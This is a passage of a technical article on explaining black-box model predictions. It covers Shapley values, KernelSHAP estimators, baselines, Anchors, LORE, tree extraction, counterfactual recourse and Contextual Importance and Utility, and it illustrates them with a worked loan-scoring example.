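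Both calculations are correct. Second-class men survived less often than other men (7.8% against 20.8%), but second-class boys survived far more often than other boys (91.7% against 31.9%). Adding the separate effects of class and age to the overall rate predicts 33.7% for a second-class boy, 58 points below the actual rate. That difference is an interaction between class and age, and there is no more reason to assign it to one feature than to the other.

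Gosiewska and Biecek's method, iBreakDown, lists such an interaction as a single entry. It first measures how much fixing each feature alone changes the average prediction. It then does the same for every pair and subtracts the two separate effects, which leaves the interaction. It ranks features and interactions by size and works down the list, skipping any entry that contains a feature it has already used. For the boy, it assigns age and class a joint contribution of 0.535, which removes the contradiction about second class.

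The order still matters. The contributions must total 0.556, so sex contributes about +0.02 when the pair is counted first, compared with −0.19 when sex is counted first. In this model, being male barely changes the prediction for a small child in second class.

iBreakDown can also miss an interaction. In the loan example, fixing income and debt together moves the average by 0.475, and subtracting their separate effects of 0.225 and 0.125 leaves an interaction of 0.125. Income alone ranks higher, at 0.225. Once income is on the list the pair is no longer available, so iBreakDown reports three separate contributions, although the formula contains a large interaction.

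Gosiewska and Biecek applied iBreakDown to 28 data sets to find out how common interactions are. They trained four models on each data set and explained 50 predictions per model, 5,600 in all. They write that about 71% of the explanations included an interaction, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036, or 36%.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
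| Random forest | 715 | 51% |
| Boosted trees, three levels of tests | 650 | 46% |
| Boosted trees, two levels | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, one level | 205 | 15% |

The last row checks the method on models that contain no interactions. A tree with one level tests a single feature, so a sum of such trees is additive. iBreakDown still flagged interactions in 205 explanations, 192 of them from four data sets. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these false detections to correlations in the data. The method also has no test of statistical significance, so small samples can produce errors. The benchmark suggests that a plain list of contributions often leaves out an interaction when the model is flexible, but an analyst should check any particular interaction by querying the model directly.

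### Averaging over every order

The analyst can average over all the orders instead of choosing one. The loan's three features can be ordered in six ways. Income comes before debt in three of them and after it in the other three, so income's average contribution is (0.225 + 0.35)/2 = 0.2875. Debt's is (0.25 + 0.125)/2 = 0.1875, and the record's is 0.05. These averages are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings.

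The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S of features without i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S with i added) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. No feature comes before income in 1/3 of the orders, only the record does in 1/6, only debt does in 1/6, and both do in 1/3. Income adds 0.225 in the first two cases and 0.35 in the other two, so its average contribution is again 0.2875.

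The formula divides every interaction equally among the features involved. The interaction between income and debt was 0.125, so each receives 0.0625 on top of its separate effect.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, list four axioms and state that only this formula satisfies all of them. Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to the total. Symmetry requires two features to receive the same amount if they make the same difference to every set. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never makes a difference. Linearity requires each feature's contribution for a sum of two models to equal the sum of its contributions for the two models.

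Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these results to a wide audience under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They considered explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number per feature, as LIME's do, and proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The explanation must match the prediction exactly, and missing features must receive zero. The third condition, consistency, requires that a feature's number not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation. LIME's usual settings violate the first condition, the third, or both.

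The proof takes v as given, and much of the analyst's discretion is in choosing v. The proof also doesn't show that readers want to know an equal split. An applicant who reads "low debt: 0.1875" might expect high debt to lower the score by about that much, but it would lower the score by 0.5. Researchers have since proved that Shapley values can mislead in other ways, even when computed exactly.

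Averaging can also hide that a feature's contribution changes sign between orders. For the boy on the *Titanic*, Gosiewska and Biecek report SHAP values of +0.41 for age, +0.24 for second class and −0.09 for sex. The average of +0.24 doesn't show that class was negative in some orders, so they suggest plotting the range across orders beside each average. LIME's values for the same boy were −0.16 for age, −0.03 for class and +0.41 for sex, all opposite in sign to SHAP's. They attribute such disagreements to interactions, but a complete reversal might also mean that the LIME figures refer to the probability of dying.

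Analysts often rank features for the whole model by their average absolute SHAP value over many people. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, point out that this ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If both very low and very high values of a feature raise a risk score, the feature can rank first even though a straight line fitted to its effect is flat.

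### KernelSHAP and its cost

The exact formula needs v for every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Each value of v is an average, so if the analyst averages over 100 people, each set takes 100 queries.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP reduces the number of sets by turning the calculation into a regression on rows of ones and zeros, like LIME's. The regression predicts v, and it uses different weights. A set with s of the d features has the weight

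(d − 1) / ( C(d, s) × s × (d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of different sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the average prediction and the applicant's prediction exactly. The coefficients therefore add up to the difference between the two. With ten features, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five. LIME favours copies close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives equal weight to copies that share one feature with the applicant and copies that share all but one. This symmetry reflects the averaging over orders, in which a feature comes first as often as it comes last.

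The regression for the loan can be done by hand. With three features, the six sets other than the empty and full ones all have the same weight. Fixing only income raises the average score from 0.375 to 0.6, which would give income a coefficient of 0.225. Fixing only debt and the record gives an average of 0.55, which leaves 0.35 for income. The regression gives income a coefficient halfway between the two, 0.2875, which is its Shapley value.

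With more features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of sets, and the result approaches the Shapley values as the sample grows. Accuracy improves considerably if every sampled set is paired with its complement, as {income} was with {debt, record} in the calculation above. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that this paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression that includes every pairwise interaction, without having to fit it.

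The paper by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues gives a more general reason. Any v is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a set is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Taking half the difference between the values of a set and its complement gives the odd part directly and cancels the even part, which would otherwise interfere with the estimate. Their method, OddSHAP, uses boosted trees to find the larger interactions that matter, then fits a regression to the odd part alone.

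In a comparison with ten other estimators on eight problems, with roughly 100 sets evaluated per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50. RegressionMSR, which also uses boosted trees, was second at 2.62. OddSHAP had the smallest error on the four problems with 60 or more features. For a crime data set with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for RegressionMSR and 0.75 for LeverageSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP with an improved sampling scheme. On each of the four smaller problems, at least one other method did better.

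The number of sets needed grows slowly enough for the methods to handle large inputs. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), with n features, a sample size proportional to n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP, or n log² n for LeverageSHAP, is enough to keep the secondary errors small compared with ordinary sampling noise. These are growth rates, so they don't give an exact number of queries.

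All these methods fix their sampling scheme before querying the model. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outputs so far to choose the next pair of sets. It fits a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, then queries the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version of this approach could take hours or days because it refitted the statistical model after every query. ShapleyOG cuts the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. Given the same total time, it was more accurate on average than the best fixed schemes when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. If an evaluation takes only a thousandth of a second, it may be better to spend the time on more queries.

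### Filling in a missing feature

Faster estimators approximate the Shapley values of a given v more closely, but the analyst still has to choose v. Most models need a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires a rule for filling in the features outside S. Marginal averaging draws their values from the whole population, while conditional averaging draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features in S. The two rules agree when the features are independent, as in the loan example, and usually disagree otherwise.

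Suppose the bank's form also asks about home ownership, which the formula ignores, and that in this population the homeowners are exactly the people with high incomes. Suppose also that a second bank uses the same formula with home ownership in place of income. The two banks give every real applicant the same score. The Shapley values for the applicant with all the advantages are:

| Averaging | Formula uses | Income | Home ownership | Low debt | Clean record |
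|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | income | 0.2875 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.05 |
| Marginal | home ownership | 0 | 0.2875 | 0.1875 | 0.05 |
| Conditional | either | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.05 |

Marginal averaging identifies the feature that each formula uses by querying the banks about homeowners with low incomes, who don't exist. With a learned model, the explanation would rest on outputs that may mean little. Any method that replaces features at random has this problem.

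Conditional averaging avoids impossible applicants, but it gives home ownership a contribution even though the formula doesn't use it. Adding this one irrelevant question to the form cut income's contribution by more than half and made low debt look like the main reason for the score. If the analyst includes race among the features, conditional averaging could also credit race in a model that never received it, which is the fault Rudin described in explanations of reoffending scores.

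*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether such indirect influence should count. Adler and colleagues think detecting it is useful, while Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. Conditional averages are also harder to compute, because the analyst needs a second model to describe how the features depend on one another.

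Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal averaging because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, so the values averaged over for that feature should not depend on the remaining features. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages, but to make the calculation practical they assumed that features were independent, which made the averages marginal. In Janzing and colleagues' view, SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages from the start, and later attempts to compute the conditional ones were a mistake.

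The marginal answer is the relevant one for checking whether a lender's formula uses a particular input, provided the impossible applicants don't distort it. The conditional answer may be more useful for studying which groups receive high scores, although it describes the population as well as the model.

The distinction also casts doubt on Gosiewska and Biecek's explanation that correlated inputs cause the interactions flagged in additive models. With marginal averaging, an additive formula never shows an interaction, however strongly its inputs correlate, so correlation can be the cause only if the averages were conditional. Another possible cause is the output scale. Boosted classifiers usually add up log-odds, and converting the sum to a probability can create interactions.

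*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, which sets the known features to the applicant's values and lets the other features change as a result. If a higher income helps people pay off debts, income receives credit for its effect on debt as well as for its direct effect on the score. It receives credit only for the direct effect if people with high incomes just happen to have low debts. The analyst must know, or assume, which features cause which.

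A contribution of zero means something different under each rule. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the interpretation of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the choice of v. The table above gives home ownership either 0 or 0.133 for the same formula and applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and asks researchers to report the value function and the baseline with every set of contributions.

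### Compared with whom?

Contributions explain how a prediction differs from a baseline, so they depend on the baseline chosen. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a neural network trained on a US health survey to predict whether someone will die within fifteen years. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man, first using the whole survey population as the baseline. Age and sex dominated the explanation because the population included many younger people and women.

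The second explanation compared him only with other older men. Sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity became much more important, because he was active and older people tend to be less active than the general population. The model, the man and the prediction were the same in both cases. The first explanation describes his risk relative to people in general, while the second describes it relative to his peers, which is closer to what an epidemiologist would want to know.

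The loan shows the same effect in numbers. All four rows of this table are correct Shapley values for the applicant who scored 0.9.

| Compared with | Their average score | Income | Debt | Record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.375 | 0.2875 | 0.1875 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Applicants with high incomes | 0.600 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.300 |
| Applicants the bank refuses | 0.217 | 0.383 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.683 |
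| The applicant with no advantages | 0.100 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.800 |

Income contributes nothing in the second row because everyone in the comparison group has the same income as the applicant. A bank that wanted to play down the role of income could choose that group as its baseline without reporting any false numbers.

The last row uses a single person as the baseline, and the other rows are averages of comparisons with one person at a time. Chen and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values are in general averages of this kind, and they recommend using many baselines instead of one. A single baseline can hide the contribution of features that match it. When they explained an image classifier using an all-black image as the baseline, dark pixels received almost no credit, even where they formed part of the object, because replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing.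 With 1,000 random training images as baselines, the dark pixels received a substantial share of the credit.

Chen and colleagues suggest choosing a comparison group by clustering people by characteristics they can't change, such as age and sex. This reduces the contributions of those characteristics and highlights characteristics a person might be able to act on. It may also produce fewer impossible combinations of features, since the method fills in missing features from similar people.

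They tested the suggestion by replacing older men's features, in order of importance, with the group's average values. Explanations that used older men as the baseline predicted the resulting changes much better than those that used the whole population. The test favours that baseline because the replacement values come from the same group. It confirms that the baseline suits questions about older men, but an analyst who wants to know how they differ from everyone else still needs the wider population.

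## Rules, decision trees and counterfactuals

A refused applicant who receives a list of contributions may still not know which change would have led to approval, or whether the same reasons apply to anyone else. Counterfactuals and rules address these questions more directly. A counterfactual is an altered input that would have received a different decision. A rule gives conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same.

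### Rules that hold a decision in place

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income is high and debt is low". They test each rule on altered copies of the input and measure two things:

precision = the share of copies satisfying the rule that receive the same decision as the original

coverage = the share of all copies that satisfy the rule

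A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen level, which the original paper sets at 0.95. The eight kinds of applicant can serve as the copies for the loan applicant with all three advantages, whom the bank approves.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.25 | 1 |
| Record clean | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Income high | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Debt low | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income high and record clean | 0.5 | 0.25 |
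| Income high and debt low | 1 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

The search starts with no conditions. It tries adding each condition that is true of the applicant and keeps the one with the highest precision. Here income and debt tie at 0.5, so suppose it keeps income. In the next round, adding the clean record leaves precision at 0.5, while adding low debt raises it to 1, and the search stops. A third condition would halve the coverage without raising precision.

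With more features, the analyst has to estimate precision from samples, and every sample requires a query, so the algorithm concentrates on the candidate rules that are hardest to separate. It takes the rule with the highest estimated precision and, from the rest, the rule whose precision could plausibly be highest. It queries one new copy for each and repeats until the top rule is clearly more precise or the two are within 0.1 of each other. It then samples the top rule until it can tell with 95% confidence whether the rule is an anchor. Because a search that keeps only one rule can't undo a bad early choice, the full version keeps ten at each length and returns the anchor with the highest coverage.

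Some anchors expose faults quickly. One system answered questions about a photograph of a dog, and the single word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system gave that answer even to a nonsensical question about a toenail in a flowchart. For a model that predicted which loans would go bad, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict "bad loan". For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor also had to include the size of the loan.

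Ribeiro and colleagues simulated readers who used the explanation of one case to predict the model's decisions on others. Across three data sets and three kinds of model, readers with anchors were right 93% to 100% of the time on average, compared with 66% to 81% for readers with LIME. But the anchor readers made predictions only where the rule applied, while the LIME readers had to predict every case. When the LIME readers could also abstain and were tuned to the same precision, anchors covered more cases in only four of the nine comparisons. That tuning used the test answers, which no real reader would have. The average anchor covered between 1% and 29% of the test cases, so a single anchor leaves most of a model's behaviour unexplained.

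Coverage is lowest near a decision boundary. For a man whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, almost any change to his features reversed the prediction, so the anchor had to list nine of the twelve and would apply to few other people.

An anchor also doesn't show an applicant what to change. Someone with a low income and high debt has two equally good anchors for refusal, "income low" and "debt high", each with precision 1 and coverage 0.5. If the bank reports only the first, the applicant might raise their income, and the bank would still refuse them because of the debt.

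### Reading a rule from a fitted tree

LORE, a method that Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced, gives both a rule for the decision and rules for reversing it. LIME draws its copies without regard to the decisions they receive. LORE breeds two sets of copies, one with the applicant's decision and one with the opposite decision, so that both sides of the boundary are well represented. A genetic algorithm starts with identical copies of the applicant. Over ten generations it swaps values between copies, replaces some values at random, and favours the copies with the highest scores. For the first set, the score is

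score of z = [1 if z gets the same decision as x] + (1 − distance from x to z) − [1 if z is identical to x]

For the second set, the first term rewards a different decision.

LORE then fits a decision tree to the copies. In the paper's example, the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse". To find the counterfactual rules, LORE goes through every path that ends in approval and counts the conditions the clerk fails. It discards two paths that require two changes each and keeps the two that require only one, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job.

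Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME on three data sets and three kinds of black box, measuring how often each surrogate gave the applicant the same decision as the black box. LORE did better in six of the nine comparisons and LIME in three, two of which involved neural networks. LORE's lowest score was 0.90, so about one in ten of its explanations in that comparison gave reasons for a decision the black box had not made.

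LORE's rules were about as precise as anchors and covered more cases. They also changed less when the researchers ran each method ten times on the same case. For support vector machines on German credit data, the overlap in features between runs was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. On data about criminal defendants, the overlap was nearly the same for both, at 0.71 for LORE and 0.70 for Anchors.

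The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. When the researchers altered an applicant just enough to satisfy one of these rules, the black box agreed with the tree only 59% of the time. Other ways of generating the copies did worse, at 35% to 50%. An applicant who followed LORE's advice exactly would therefore have been refused again about four times in ten. The altered applicant sits just past a threshold in the tree, where a small error in the threshold's position matters most. An analyst can catch these failures by testing the altered applicant on the black box before giving the advice.

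### Short programs

Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, proposed using a short program as a more general surrogate. The program combines features and numbers using arithmetic, "and", "or", "not" and if-then-else, so decision trees and weighted sums are both special cases. The objective is the same as LIME's, with a complexity penalty that rules out programs with eight or more parts. The search repeatedly adds, removes or replaces parts at random to find a program that matches the black box better.

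Describing the bank's decisions takes only three parts: "income high", "and", "debt low". Its scoring formula takes fifteen, counting every number, feature and arithmetic sign, so it would exceed the limit. The paper shows a few programs for two data sets but doesn't measure how well such programs match black boxes in general. In one example, the black box was a small decision tree that predicted hospital readmission. The program nearly reproduced the tree but left out its check that the patient was still alive.

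### One tree for a whole model

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) returned to TREPAN's aim of imitating the entire black box with a single tree. Like TREPAN, its algorithm generates new inputs for the black box to label, so that deeper branches have enough examples. It estimates how the inputs are distributed and, before each split, draws new ones that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far. Another earlier method drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that didn't fit the branch, which left few for deeper branches.

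In all twelve comparisons, the extracted trees matched the black box better than trees from CART, a standard algorithm that doesn't generate new inputs. Some gains were small, such as a rise in agreement from 0.945 to 0.957 (where 1 is perfect) for a model that classified breast tumours. For a program that controlled a swinging pendulum, the error fell by two thirds. But the tree extracted from a program that drove a car up a hill chose the same action as the program only 81% of the time.

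The most useful result came from a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes. In the extracted tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in that group with no earlier visit had a higher risk than those with one. A clinic that relied on the forest might have withheld preventive care from people who needed it.

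A list of feature contributions for the whole model would probably have missed this. None of the diagnoses was among the forest's forty most influential features, because they mattered only for older patients with high cholesterol. Abdominal pain had a slight positive correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008) but a negative one within that group (−0.098). A path of tests can show that a feature matters only under certain conditions, which a single number per feature averages over.

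Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, suggest building the global explanation from local rules instead. For example, one rule might be to refuse credit when a customer's credit balance is at most 200 and their checking balance is at most 300, and another might have the two limits swapped. Their method would merge these into "credit balance at most a, checking balance at most 500 − a", for any a from 200 to 300. The merged rule is more compact and suggests that the total matters. But it also covers a customer with 250 in each account, whom neither original rule covered, so the analyst has to query the black box again to check whether the rule is right about that customer.

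### The order of the tests

The path through a tree need not match the steps the model took. Two trees reproduce all eight of the bank's decisions. One tests income first, then debt if income is high, while the other tests debt first, then income if debt is low. For a refused applicant with a high income and high debt, the first tree gives the path "income high, debt high, refuse" and the second gives "debt high, refuse". The first path includes the high income even though it was not a reason for refusal.

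The path is therefore a sequence of stages in the surrogate, not in the bank's own calculation, and the algorithm that built the tree determines its order. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest, the tests in corresponding positions were identical 52% of the time with 2,000 samples and 67% of the time with 20,000.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

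Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people only what would have led to a different result. A lender might write that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model to use this information. To find the altered input x′, they solve

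minimise over x′, and maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered input, y′ is the score the person wants, and d is the distance between the original and altered inputs. The first term penalises missing the wanted score, and the second penalises larger changes to the input. In practice, the algorithm finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

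In the loan example, an applicant with a high income, high debt and a clean record scores 0.4, and the bank refuses. With low debt, the same applicant would score 0.9. Changing either of the other two features would lower the score, so reducing the debt is the only single change that would lead the bank to approve the loan.

Numerical features usually allow many counterfactuals. Suppose a third bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least £30,000, and an applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. The bank would approve them if they earned £10,000 more, cleared the debt, or earned £5,000 more and repaid £5,000. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) counts any input with a different decision as a counterfactual, so there may be infinitely many. It uses a cost function to choose among them.

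Which counterfactual the applicant receives can depend on how distance is measured. A squared distance favours spreading the change across features, here £5,000 on each. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to alter fewer features, and divide each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data. If incomes vary twice as much as debts, the £10,000 rise in income is the smallest change by this measure. But a feature that varies widely between people, such as age, isn't necessarily easy for any one person to change.

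Researchers tried several distance measures on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain squared distance, some counterfactuals called for impossible earlier grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. With a scaled absolute distance, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam score changed. For the two black students, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. For the three white students, race stayed the same, although the network was the same. A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged therefore doesn't show that the model ignores that feature.

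Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that needs the model's gradients. Other search methods only need to query the model. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compares three of them on 3,357 cases. What-If finds the most similar real person who received the favourable decision. NICE substitutes one feature at a time to keep the number of changes small. MOC evolves a set of candidates that balance several aims, including a small change and resemblance to real data.

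These aims conflict. A counterfactual taken from a real person's data is certainly possible, but that person may differ from the applicant in many ways. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, therefore reports separate measures for whether the counterfactual really changes the decision, how much it alters the input, how many features it alters and how close it is to real data.

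None of these searches proves that the change it finds is the smallest possible, but exact optimisation can, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in a survey. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one common class of problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, though large problems remain difficult. The proof usually requires writing the model into the problem as equations, which an outside auditor who can only query the model cannot do.

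### Changes a person can make

Researchers use the term recourse for advice on how to reverse a decision. Some restrictions on the changes it can suggest are simple to add. For example, *RecourseBench* forbids changes to age and sex when it tests methods on income data. Accounting for how one change causes others is harder. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises the objection that a counterfactual describes the situation people need to reach but not how to reach it.

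*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that acting on the nearest counterfactual can be wasteful or even impossible. Suppose the applicant who needs a gap of £30,000 between income and debt can pay off £250 of debt with every extra £1,000 of income. An £8,000 rise in income would then be enough, because the debt would fall by £2,000. The nearest counterfactual treats the two features as independent, so it requires a rise of £10,000. The paper proposes searching over actions instead of altered inputs, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

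Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out causal models. They argued that accurate ones are very hard to build and that counterfactuals are useful without them, for instance to help people find errors in their data. This argument is reasonable when counterfactuals are used to check a decision, but weaker when they are used to advise people on what to do next. Querying the model shows how its output changes with a different income, but not how a change in income would affect the person's debts.

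### Changing the score without changing the outcome

Advice can also work on the model and fail in the world. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, and the model might then predict no infection, but the visitor would be as infectious as before. Their method looks for the cheapest action that makes the real outcome good with a chosen probability γ:

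minimise cost(a) subject to P(the real outcome is good after action a) ≥ γ

If the model's predictions remain accurate after people act, the advice also leads to acceptance with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the model's threshold. For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.9.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated data sets. In the three where people could game the model, ordinary counterfactuals and earlier causal methods almost never improved the real outcome. For applicants to a programming job, those methods recommended only improving their GitHub profile, for instance by adding more commits (recorded code changes). The new method recommended a degree or more experience, which would take far more effort. The researchers also trained other, equally accurate models on the same data. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older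 methods' advice, but they accepted people who had really improved about as often as the original model did.

The experiments relied on correct causal knowledge, which is rare in practice. König and colleagues also distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. Someone who suspects that a model judged them by their country of origin needs to see a counterfactual that changes the country, even though they could never act on it. A search restricted to useful actions would leave out that evidence.

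### When the lender updates its model

Advice takes time to follow, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. The advice itself can contribute to the model's replacement, since applicants who follow it become part of the data for the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which the updated model must accept anyone whose changes were enough for the original, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed such advice.

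In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study how a lender could reach a stable model, meaning one that retraining no longer changes. In their example of gaming, applicants open dummy credit card accounts, which raises their scores without making them more likely to repay. The lender then retrains, the accounts lose their value as a signal, and the old advice stops working. They prove that a lender who repeatedly recommends changes, observes the results and retrains will reach a stable model, as long as people don't respond too strongly to the advice. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, models that took causes into account gave applicants less incentive to game them.

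The proof assumes that the score is linear and that the cost grows with the square of the effort. Under these assumptions, the best recommendation is the same for every applicant, whatever their income or debts.

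## Intermediate concepts and chains of models

The methods described so far explain a decision in terms of the model's inputs. A lender's form may have dozens of them, and an applicant might prefer to hear first that the problem is their ability to pay, and then that their debts are the reason. An analyst can create an intermediate concept, such as ability to pay, by grouping inputs under a name. Alternatively, the system itself may compute an intermediate value, such as a credit score, that it uses in the final decision.

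### Importance and utility

Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which Främling developed in the 1990s, handles groups of features the same way as single features. The method came out of a decision about where to put a waste disposal site in the Rhône-Alpes region of France, with 15 criteria and more than 3,000 possible sites. Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar (2019), in *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility*, note that the recommendation had to make sense to the people living near the chosen site.

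Decision analysts often handle such problems with a weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight, which expresses its importance, and each option has a utility on that criterion, which expresses how favourable its value is. A cheap car with a weak engine has a high utility for price and a low one for power, even if the buyer cares equally about both. CIU extends the two ideas to models that are not weighted sums:

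importance = (max − min) / (MAX − MIN)

utility = (f(x) − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the model's lowest and highest outputs when only the feature or group in question changes and everything else keeps the applicant's values. MIN and MAX are the model's lowest and highest outputs overall, and f(x) is the model's output for the applicant.

The bank's scores run from 0.1 to 0.9. For the applicant with all three advantages, changing income moves the score between 0.2 and 0.9, so the importance of income is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The importance of debt is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the importance of the record is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. All three utilities are 1, because no change could raise this applicant's score. The importances add up to 1.625 because CIU counts the 0.5 that income and debt produce together toward both of them.

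Utility is more informative when the bank refuses someone. An applicant with a high income, high debt and a clean record scores 0.4. Debt again has an importance of 0.625, but its utility is 0, so it strongly affects the score and has the least favorable value possible. The record has an importance of 0.125 and a utility of 1.

The contributions in a LIME or SHAP explanation merge these two quantities into one. Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, defines a comparable number:

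influence = importance × (utility − reference)

The reference is the utility that counts as neutral, such as 0.5 or the average prediction. A feature with neutral utility has zero influence, however important it is. An applicant whose features are all average could therefore receive a list of zeros, which Främling calls a null explanation. Främling (2022) concludes that influence is inadequate for explaining outcomes, even for simple models. That conclusion is too strong when a reader wants to know why their score differs from the average, because contributions are designed for that comparison and CIU's importances are not. But a reader who sees "income: 0" may well conclude that the bank ignores income, a mistake that CIU prevents.

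CIU needs no baseline to calculate importance, but it needs a range of values for each feature, which the Python software takes from the training data by default. A single applicant in that data with an income of ten million pounds could widen the income range for everyone, however rare such incomes are, because the formula uses only the extremes.

### Finding the highest and lowest outputs

To estimate min and max, the software queries the model at every combination of the lowest and highest values of the group's numerical features and the categories of its categorical features. If this takes fewer queries than the analyst requested, the software adds queries with random values to make up the difference. The default is 100 queries, which Främling considers adequate for most single features. For a group of ten numerical features, the combinations of lowest and highest values alone take 1,024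 queries.

In an earlier experiment, Främling explained the same case 50 times. CIU's values varied little or not at all, while LIME's and the estimated Shapley values varied considerably. Random queries can still miss an extreme. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (Patil and Främling, 2023) explains a random forest's prediction that an eight-year-old boy on the *Titanic* had a 63.6% chance of survival. The first explanation gives the boy's fare an importance of 0.166 and a utility of 0.434, so changing the fare could raise his chance to 73% at most. A later explanation of the same prediction implies that changing the fare could raise it to 82%. This wider range increases the fare's importance to about 0.26, which moves it from below ticket class (0.212) to above it.

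Some queries may also describe impossible inputs. Främling regards this as harmless if the model's outputs stay within bounds on unfamiliar data, as a random forest's do. Even within those bounds, a forest can predict a lower price for an impossible house than for any realistic variant of the house in question, which would exaggerate the importance of the feature the analyst changed.

### Grouping features into concepts

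An intermediate concept is a named group of features. An analyst might group income and debt as "ability to pay". For the applicant with all three advantages, changing both features moves the score between 0.2 and 0.9, so the group's importance is 0.875. Income alone has the same importance, because a low income already lowers the score as far as the two features together can. The table compares this applicant with two others.

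| Applicant | Score | Income | Debt | Record | Ability to pay | Utility of ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt, clean record | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| High income, high debt, clean record | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
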